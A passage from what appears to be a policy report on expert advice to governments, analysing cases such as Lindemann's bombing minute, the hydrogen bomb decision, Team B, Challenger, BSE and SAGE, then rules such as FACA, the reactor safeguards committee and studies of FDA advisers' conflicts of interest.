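| Share hitting built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons hitting built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless | 20–40 million | 5–10 million |

Snow said that Tizard and Blackett, another physicist, had found the estimate five or six times too high, but in Tizard's memorandum of 20 April the gap is fourfold. Tizard thought that bombing on this scale would do great damage but would not be decisive, and that Britain might meanwhile lose the war at sea for lack of aircraft. But he told the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, only with attempting it with too small a force. Lindemann replied that he had chosen the round figure of 10,000 partly to save Churchill some arithmetic, and that even Tizard's tonnage would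 be catastrophic for Germany.

The bombing went ahead, but Lindemann had not started it. Six weeks before his minute, the Air Ministry had told Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians its main target. The head of the air force, Sir Charles Portal, had added that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. Lindemann was also not the only person to reach such figures. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley*, found only slight differences between his tonnage and an estimate by Arthur Tedder, a senior air force commander. Sinclair and Portal liked the minute but warned Churchill that it depended on four conditions, including that half the bombs hit their targets. Churchill therefore knew when he decided that the minute relied on this number, which was the most doubtful one.

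In April 1942 the government asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, for an independent review of what the bombing would achieve over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. He couldn't work out how much harm the German raids had done to Britain, so he had nothing to measure the British raids against. He concluded that much depended on whether Russia held out. The head of the navy then cited his report as a reason to move bombers to the war at sea, while Portal said it proved nothing.

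Lindemann's forecast about morale was wrong, since Germany fought on until 1945. Snow said the post-war bombing survey had found Lindemann's estimates of destruction ten times too high. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Jardine, 2012) quotes Blackett's verdict that the offensive was "an expensive failure". By Blackett's figures, the offensive killed about 500,000 Germans, and Britain and America lost 160,000 airmen, while German war production kept rising. The tenfold error is harder to interpret, because Lindemann had assumed the government would concentrate its bombers on Germany, but in 1942 it moved six squadrons to protect shipping. Tizard had also underestimated how well the Germans would hold out, though by less.

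Snow concluded that a handful of people make a country's most important choices in secret, without first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on. He argued that a single scientist among non-scientist decision-makers is dangerous, however wise he is. He wanted more people in government who could follow a scientific argument, so that no adviser went unchallenged.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin doubted that any rule could achieve this. In *Scientist-Overlord* (1962), he pointed out that Lindemann's power came from being Churchill's confidant, and that nobody can stop a prime minister from having one. He thought Churchill's judgement of the advice was the worse failure. The historian Geoffrey Barraclough, in The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961), agreed with Snow that the bombing's opponents had nothing "so simple and unified" to offer instead. But he noted that many non-scientists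 had also doubted the policy, so a shortage of scientists was not obviously the problem. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, defends Churchill by naming several other scientific advisers who disputed the estimates. This is a fair answer to the claim that Churchill heard only one view, but it doesn't do much to answer Toulmin's complaint, since Churchill still preferred Lindemann's estimates.

### The hydrogen bomb

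Snow counted the American decision to build a hydrogen bomb among these secret choices. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a weapon hundreds of times more powerful.

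Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They first heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ninth adviser, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe but had written to Oppenheimer that he disliked the idea yet could not conclude that the country should hold back. The committee's unanimity therefore covered only the eight members who attended.

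The General Advisory Committee (1949) kept the physics mostly separate from its recommendations, which members signed in two annexes. It declined to give odds for any particular design of the hydrogen bomb and said only a full test could show whether one worked. But it thought "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

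None of the eight supported an all-out effort. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the United States should never build the weapon, because there was no limit to its power and it might become a tool of genocide. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon evil in any light, but wanted the American commitment not to build it to depend on how the Soviets responded to a proposal to renounce it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test by anyone who broke such a pledge. The committee still supported atomic bombs, and urged the commission to study ways of producing more material for them and to work harder on versions for the battlefield.

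The majority annex said it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all, though the same six people had just put the chance at better than even. The two statements are consistent, since a 60% chance, for example, is far from certain, but a president who read only the annex would have expected failure.

Other experts pressed for the hydrogen bomb, arguing that the Soviets would build it whatever America did. Edward Teller had worked on the idea since the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, offered to help build the reactors the bomb would need. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote directly to President Truman after most of his colleagues came out against a crash programme. Truman gave the question to two cabinet members and the commission's chairman, met them for a few minutes on 31 January 1950, and announced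 that work would go on.

For the next year the doubters looked right, because new calculations showed that Teller's existing design would probably not work. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design, which used radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fuel. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952, three years after the committee's report. The forecast of better than even odds within five years came true, though by a method nobody at the meeting had known about.

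The committee did worse on other questions. It thought the Soviets were far from certain to have such a bomb within a decade, but they tested a smaller device that used some of the same reactions in 1953 and a bomb of the new type in 1955. It saw no chance that smaller hydrogen bombs would be an economical alternative to atomic ones, but compact versions later became standard on missiles.

Later events cannot show whether the advice was wise, because nobody tried restraint. Soviet scientists had begun their work before the committee met. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. Defenders of Fermi and Rabi can reply that a pledge would have carried little risk if a Soviet test was easy to detect. American laboratories could have continued theoretical studies in the meantime.

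In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the charges against him included opposing the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission voted 4–1 in June 1954 not to restore the clearance, with Lewis Strauss, by then its chairman, in the majority. The majority cited Oppenheimer's character and his associations with communists, and denied that it was punishing an opinion. Even so, other advisers could see that his advice had been among the charges. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. Presidents can also remove inconvenient advisers without a hearing, as Richard Nixon did when he abolished his Science Advisory Committee.

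### Team B

The third case also involves Teller. By 1975 he sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who believed that the CIA and other agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The board asked President Ford to let a separate team analyse the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, delayed a decision. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) gives the fullest account of what followed.

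There were three outside teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. Board members helped choose them. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on objectives, which first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Powerbase's *Team B* lists Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz among its participants, and Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* adds General Daniel Graham. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official, later complained that all of them had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm", as quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*.

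Pipes's team reported in December 1976 that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The team said American analysts had missed this because they assumed that Soviet planners thought about deterrence the way Americans did.

Several of its specific claims were wrong or unsupported. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for tracking submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. No evidence could have counted against that claim, and no such system came to light.

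The agencies' analysts could object when the two sides met, but their managers sent fairly junior people to argue with some of the best-known names in the field. The Senate committee found that the way the board and Bush set up Pipes's team had "predetermined" its conclusions. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentary in the CIA's files, was less critical of the team than either. It called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", but said the team was nearly right that analysts had put too little effort into understanding how the Soviet leaders thought.

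The team's immediate effect on the official estimate is unclear. Newspapers reported that the team had completely reversed it, but the Senate committee denied this. The team had a larger effect on opinion. Somebody leaked its findings to the press, and little more than a year later Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that the team's view had gone "from heresy to respectability". Some of the team's members later served in the Reagan administration.

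Moynihan also gave the best defence of how the board chose the team. He argued that the team's job was to find out whether the data could support a more pessimistic conclusion, so it made sense to pick people who suspected that it could. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed people who doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. Senator Malcolm Wallop listed the mistakes that had prompted the exercise. By his account, the estimates wrongly predicted first that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they would not go far beyond it. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the team's report and argues that American assessments of adversaries still have some of the same faults.

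Those earlier mistakes justified asking for a second opinion, but they were weak evidence that this one was correct. The agencies later erred in the other direction. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. If the estimates were already too high by 1976, raising them further made them less accurate.

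Pipes and his colleagues sincerely believed what they argued, and in Nemeth's experiments sincere dissenters did more good than appointed devil's advocates. But everyone on Pipes's panel thought the threat was greater than the agencies said. The Senate committee wanted future panels to represent a broad range of views. Moynihan replied, correctly, that people under criticism will call any panel unrepresentative. A broad panel might also make the challenge less clear. The theory of opposed advisers suggests instead adding a second outside team that suspected the threat was smaller than the agencies said, and having each team answer the other. The technical teams, whose questions were narrower, got on much better with the agencies' analysts, and the Senate committee thought these teams had clearly helped.

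### What the cases share, and who tells them

Each decision depended on predicting how people would behave, whether German civilians under bombing or Soviet leaders in an arms race. The advisers' technical skills were little help with that. Tizard's criticisms of the bomb tonnage were sound, and Oppenheimer's committee gave a good estimate of the odds of building the weapon, but both did worse at judging how the enemy would behave.

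Each case also includes someone who bypassed the people doing the work and appealed directly to the leader. Lindemann took his complaints to Churchill, Strauss wrote to Truman, and the advisory board went to Ford. David Sacks did the same when he phoned President Trump in May 2026. Such appeals are a poor guide to who was right, though, since Strauss was correct that the Soviets would get the bomb.

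Three cases can't show how often such appeals do harm. Historians remember these three because they were dramatic and because, in at least two, the advice turned out badly. They rarely write books about confidants who gave a prime minister good advice. Snow's story includes a counterexample to his lesson. The decision to back radar was another secret choice by a handful of people, and he thought it saved the country.

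Hindsight makes the mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. In May 1942, a judge with access to secret papers could not say whether bombing would work. In 1949, no reader of the committee's report could have known about a design that two people first thought of in 1951. Lindemann deserves less blame for being wrong about aircraft production than for being sure about morale when the people who had studied it were not.

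Many of those who told these histories had also taken part in them. Snow and Blackett had been on Tizard's side, and the history they wrote in the 1960s restored his reputation and damaged Lindemann's. Zuckerman, who complained that Lindemann had reversed the meaning of the Hull survey, went on to direct Britain's official postwar study of the bombing. Jardine, who on balance agrees with Snow, is the daughter of one of his friends. In 1953, eight years before the official history came out, Sir Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command, protested that the government had given it to a professor chosen by Labour. The senators who wrote about Team B avoided some of this by declining to judge whose estimates were correct. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was true.

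## Case histories from spaceflight, genetics and public health

Decision-makers sometimes ignore experts before a disaster, as people often say afterwards. In other cases the experts were wrong, or they gave a warning that someone left out of the summary sent to decision-makers. Listening more closely to experts helps only when the experts are right and the decision-maker hears what they said.

### The night before Challenger

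On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in freezing weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and rubber hardens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at about 53°F, and hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. On a teleconference on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

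According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, George Hardy, a senior engineer at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching.

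Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. Lund testified that he had instead spent the evening trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. The engineers had too little data on cold launches to prove either that this one was safe or that it was dangerous. Under the usual rule, that uncertainty would have stopped the launch, but reversing the burden of proof allowed it to go ahead.

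The engineers also missed their best argument. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which made temperature look irrelevant. But both sides were comparing only flights with damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of such a split would be less than 0.5%. The sociologist Diane Vaughan notes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that two of the commission's investigators, neither an engineer, worked out the trend after the accident. NASA's managers therefore had some reason to find the engineers' case weak, although the engineers were right.

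The people with the authority to stop the launch never heard the objection. Late that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought his level of management had settled the matter. Aldrich's superior and the launch director didn't know about the objection either, and the launch director later said he would have waited if he had known. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

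### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman compared this with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. He thought great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

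The engineers disagreed about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. An independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and engineers at the company that made the engines 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer's engineers knew the engines best, but they also had the most obvious conflict of interest.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68. If the managers' figure had been correct, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' figure of one in 100, it would have been 39%. The engineers' figure fits the record well, though it may have been too low for the early flights. NASA's analysts later put the risk on those flights nearer to one in ten.

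Feynman also explained how the managers had fooled themselves. Hot gas had burned one O-ring to a third of its radius, and in tests a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to burn at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he argued, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

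Feynman found that one part of the shuttle programme worked very differently. A separate group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as serious, and it had found only about six. Feynman called this system excellent and urged NASA to resist managers' suggestions that it could now save money by testing less. This is among the clearest examples of successful adversarial review, although the testers could run the software to see whether it worked, and reviewers cannot test a forecast that way.

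### How damage became normal

The Rogers Commission blamed managers who kept problems to themselves and a contractor that overruled its engineers to please a major customer. Vaughan began her research expecting to write about this kind of misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that in the National Archives she came to think the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's people used, and therefore how they made decisions.

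In Vaughan's account, the problem began years before the Challenger launch. The designers had predicted no damage to the joints. When damage appeared, engineers and managers first treated it as a heightened risk, then analysed it, found a local cause and declared the risk acceptable. Several flights without damage usually followed, and the next, slightly worse case then looked like something they already understood. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision seemed reasonable, and both engineers and managers took part.

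Vaughan also argues that nobody broke the rules on the night before the launch, and that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. Thiokol muted its line while its managers conferred, so people at the other two sites could not hear that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at those sites expected the launch to be cancelled. All but one of the engineers left the meeting expecting more damage but not a catastrophe.

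The two accounts differ more over the rules than over the facts. Aldrich testified that critical problems had to be reported to him, while Mulloy said that no launch rule had been broken and that the issue belonged at his level. NASA had listed the seal in 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, which supports the commission's account. Vaughan's account better explains why so many conscientious people felt they were following procedure. It is also more worrying, because dismissing a few managers would not solve the problem she describes.

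The commission recommended an outside audit of the most dangerous parts and an independent safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA. NASA created the office, planned to enlarge its safety staff by about 24% in 1987 and 35% in 1988, and gave staff a way to report dangers outside the normal chain of command.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that management had gradually undone the earlier reforms. Budget cuts had shrunk the safety staff until one person held at least three safety posts. Foam had come off on many flights, and NASA had begun to regard it as a maintenance problem.

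During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled one request and told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for another, which they could hardly do without the pictures. Like Challenger's engineers, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They had also marked their analysis of the damage as incomplete and uncertain, but a manager left out the uncertainties when condensing their presentation into a short spoken briefing.

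The board's agreement with Vaughan shows that her explanation fitted a second accident, but it is not independent confirmation, because she worked with the board. The board admired the Navy's reactor programme, whose leaders say that when nobody offers a minority opinion, management must do the critical examination itself. It recommended giving a technical authority outside the shuttle programme control over safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA created such an authority and flew 22 more missions without a loss. That is weak evidence that the reform worked, because even at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was about 68%.

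### Asilomar

At NASA the people who understood the danger had little power, but in the early years of genetic engineering scientists both judged the danger and wrote the rules. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. One kind added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA.

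In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976, but they bound only researchers it funded, and Congress never passed a law to cover the rest.

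The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, partly because they doubted that the meeting could settle those questions in under four days. They were probably right, but the omission was serious because the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme that would later use genetic engineering.

Admirers of Asilomar point out that the scientists stopped promising work before anyone was hurt, explained why in public and let journalists watch them argue. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided when to impose the pause and when to lift it. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that treating the issue as one of laboratory hazards helped biologists keep control of their field. Legal and financial interests were also at stake. Lawyers warned the participants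 that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill. And in November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-splicing method, which two of the letter's signers had invented.

Responsibility and self-interest both favoured modest rules written by scientists, so the rules can't show which motive mattered more. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, are more informative. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of them working in the field, to study them. Some scientists feared that laypeople would shut the research down. After months of hearing from both sides, the panel recommended allowing the research to continue with a few extra safeguards. The Asilomar scientists could probably have shared the decision with little disruption to their work.

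They also overestimated the danger. Gene-splicing caused none of the epidemics they had feared, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. But they had said the hazards were only potential, and they had chosen precautions that were easy to loosen. In the 1978 revision, NIH's parent department also put more members of the public on the national advisory committee and required local safety committees to include outsiders, which met part of Kennedy's objection.

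### BSE

British experts erred in the other direction about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. This fatal brain disease, which government vets identified in 1986, spread through feed containing the remains of infected cattle. In 1988 ministers asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, whether it threatened people. None specialised in this family of diseases.

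The Southwood working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". The working party relied heavily on the example of scrapie, a similar disease in sheep that it thought was probably the source of BSE. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm. The assessment was a reasonable guess, but the working party had no direct evidence about BSE in humans.

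Ministers and officials spent years repeating the first statement without the second. In May 1990 scientists announced that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, a sign that BSE might be able to infect new species. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of the brain disease CJD, most likely from BSE. This form of CJD has killed 178 people in Britain.

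The loss of the caveat had practical effects. In 1989 the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food, going further than the working party had proposed. But ministers presented the ban as an extra reassurance, not as protection against a disease that might kill people, so slaughterhouses took it less seriously. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

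An inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. Officials had treated a provisional opinion as settled science, and nobody in government had properly reviewed the reasoning behind it. Phillips also criticised the working party for not explaining why adults could safely eat the cattle offal it wanted kept out of baby food. Southwood later said his group had thought the ministry would not accept a wider ban. If so, the working party had softened its advice to suit the ministry, and ministers then softened it further.

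The BSE case therefore shows ministers relying too much on experts and quoting them selectively, rather than ignoring them. Phillips wanted advisory committees to publish their advice, give their reasons and state their uncertainty, and wanted departments to examine advice before adopting it. The government largely accepted this and issued a code of practice for scientific committees in 2001. The Food Standards Agency, which had opened shortly before Phillips reported, holds its board meetings in public.

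### SAGE and COVID-19

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government during a crisis. In early 2020 it published neither its members' names nor its minutes. In April *The Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended its meetings. The government released most of the names in May and began publishing minutes later that month.

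Secrecy made it harder for outside scientists to catch SAGE's mistakes, some of which were large. Its modellers at first thought that cases were doubling every five or six days, when the doubling time was probably closer to three. Over two weeks, cases multiply by 25 if they double every three days, but only by five if they double every six. Ministers said they were "following the science", but BBC News reported that key advisers later admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the public inquiry that scientists had been wrong to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

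In *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021), two parliamentary committees blamed groupthink. Experiments give that theory only weak support, but the committees cited specific evidence. Ministers, officials and scientists had all accepted that Britain could only slow the spread of the virus, even though several Asian countries were stopping it. Ministers said they had found it hard to overrule an apparent scientific consensus. The committees recommended involving more experts from abroad and challenging advice more openly.

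The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reached a similar verdict on the early months. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of all four UK governments as often "too little, too late". By one modelling estimate, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

The inquiry criticised the chief medical officer, Sir Chris Whitty, as well as politicians. Hugh Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the inquiry found the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March 2020. Scientists did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization.

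By the autumn the fault no longer lay with the scientists, who in September clearly and correctly warned that a second wave was coming. On 21 September 2020 SAGE listed a short national lockdown among the measures the government should consider urgently. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, heard the advice and chose milder restrictions, then ordered a lockdown in England from 5 November. He was entitled to weigh the economic cost, and it is uncertain how much a short lockdown would have achieved, since Wales tried one in October and cases soon rose again.

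Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the inquiry never explains why advisers left mistaken assumptions unchallenged, such as the idea that the public would soon tire of restrictions. Carl Heneghan was a prominent critic of lockdowns, and many scientists reject his views on them. Their question is still a good one, because knowing that experts were wrong is of little use to the next committee unless it also knows why.

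The inquiry recommended broadening SAGE by recruiting experts openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Its first report, in 2024, had already called for outside "red teams" to challenge the government's plans and assumptions. The government initially replied to the 2025 report that it would consider the recommendations and respond in due course, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Open recruitment could bring in people who make different mistakes from the existing members. But it would have done less about the main problem in early March, which was that Britain was testing so few people that even a varied committee would have had the same poor data.

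## Rules for advisory committees and their measured effects

The inquiries into BSE and COVID-19 recommended that British governments publish expert advice, recruit advisers more openly and invite outside challenge. American law has required some of this since 1972, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has its own elaborate procedures. Most of these rules are based on custom and common sense. Researchers have measured how advisers with financial ties vote and how readers interpret standard terms for probabilities. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether balanced membership, open meetings or published letters improve advice, partly because governments usually apply such rules to every committee at once, leaving no comparison group.

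### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because advisory committees had multiplied and outsiders could learn little about what they did. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) counts 1,021 committees under the law in fiscal year 2023. A committee cannot meet until someone files a charter defining its task, and the charter normally needs renewing every two years.

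A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented. An agency that chooses to set up a committee must write a plan for achieving this balance. If Congress or the president creates the committee, whoever drafts the founding text decides what balance means. The standard is loose, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce it. This requirement applied to the National AI Advisory Committee, which Mittelsteadt criticised for having so many technologists.

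The agency must announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead, and anyone may submit a written statement. The minutes must list who attended and describe each matter discussed. A federal official approves the agenda and must be present, so the agency that receives the advice also controls what the committee discusses. In 2020 government auditors found that some committees were not following the rules on minutes.

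The law's exemptions are a bigger weakness. An agency can close a meeting to protect trade secrets, and most discussions of an unreleased AI model would probably qualify. The law does not apply to groups made up only of federal employees, to people assembled to give individual advice, or to subcommittees that report to a parent committee. Committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency are also exempt, under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* chapter. David Sacks's phone call to President Trump therefore fell outside the law, as do the NSA director's consultations with other officials about which AI models to cover.

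Committee members who serve as temporary government employees must disclose their finances and address any conflicts of interest. But an agency can also appoint someone as a "representative" of an industry, a union or another group, and Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that agencies do not review representatives for conflicts of interest. The reasoning is that everyone knows whose interests they represent. An AI company's chief scientist could serve on a committee as a representative.

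Agencies rarely have to explain why they rejected a committee's advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the president to tell Congress what he will do about a presidential committee's public recommendations, or why he will do nothing. The act sets no similar duty for other committees, and only 3% of committees were created by presidential directive.

Presidents have also tried to reduce the number of committees. In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered agencies to close a third of those they had set up by choice. Auditors found in 1997 that the total had fallen by a third, but the average committee had more members and costs had risen, possibly because agencies had merged committees instead of ending their work.

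### The reactor safety committee

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission refused to publish the letter and approved construction anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law, with a duty to review licence applications and make its reports public. The reactor partly melted in 1966, but the cause was a loose metal plate that blocked the coolant, a fault the advisers had not warned of.

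The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It is independent of the commission's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. It sends them its conclusions in a public letter, to which members who disagree can add their own comments. The staff normally reply in writing, so outsiders can compare the advice with the reply. The NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026) lists the mix of skills the committee needs, from nuclear fuels to operator behavior, and missing skills are easier to check for than missing points of view.

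The commission's regulations gave the committee more to do than the statute did. They required the committee to review every licence renewal, let it start its own studies, and required the commission to respond within 90 days when the committee recommended a new rule, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). In May 2025 President Trump, in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, directed the commission to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law allows. The commission published a rule to that effect in November 2026. The rule ends compulsory review of renewals and will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the commission receives significant objections by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

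Gayed, who writes for investors, argues that the committee had become a second regulator, rechecking work the staff had already finished. He cites an estimate that dropping the review will save 87.5 hours per renewal. That is about two weeks of one person's time, which seems little time for a second look at a plant that may run another 20 years. But he also says reviews added months to the process. The committee's chairman supports the change in a statement published in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had added members to handle new reactor designs and would now have to lose them.

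Neither side can cite a count of how often the committee's letters have changed a decision. The public letters are probably the model's best feature, but the argument for them relies on the Detroit episode and similar ones.

### How drug advisers vote

Committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are much easier to study because their members vote on specific questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency records their financial interests. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with financial ties to the company whose drug was under review (the sponsor) to members with no relevant ties.

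The study reports odds ratios. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, the odds are 1 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.49 means a member with a tie has a chance of about 60%. The third column below shows this converted chance for each group. The last column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the tie had no effect.

| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor, if 50% without ties | Chance of such a result by luck |
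|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 3% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 48% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% | 0.5% |

FDA advisory committee members who owned part of the sponsor tended to vote more favourably. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), about 13% of those attending a typical meeting had conflicts, and two earlier studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes.

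In an interview with Relias Media, Pham-Kanter offered two explanations for the difference between experts with one tie and those with several. An expert with several clients depends less on any one of them, and experts whom many companies want may be more knowledgeable or more sceptical to begin with. She also worried that a biased doctor could take on extra clients in order to look neutral. The difference itself is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 about a third of the time, according to a calculation from the published figures. The advisory-board result is much stronger, but the money may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies probably invite doctors who already like their products.

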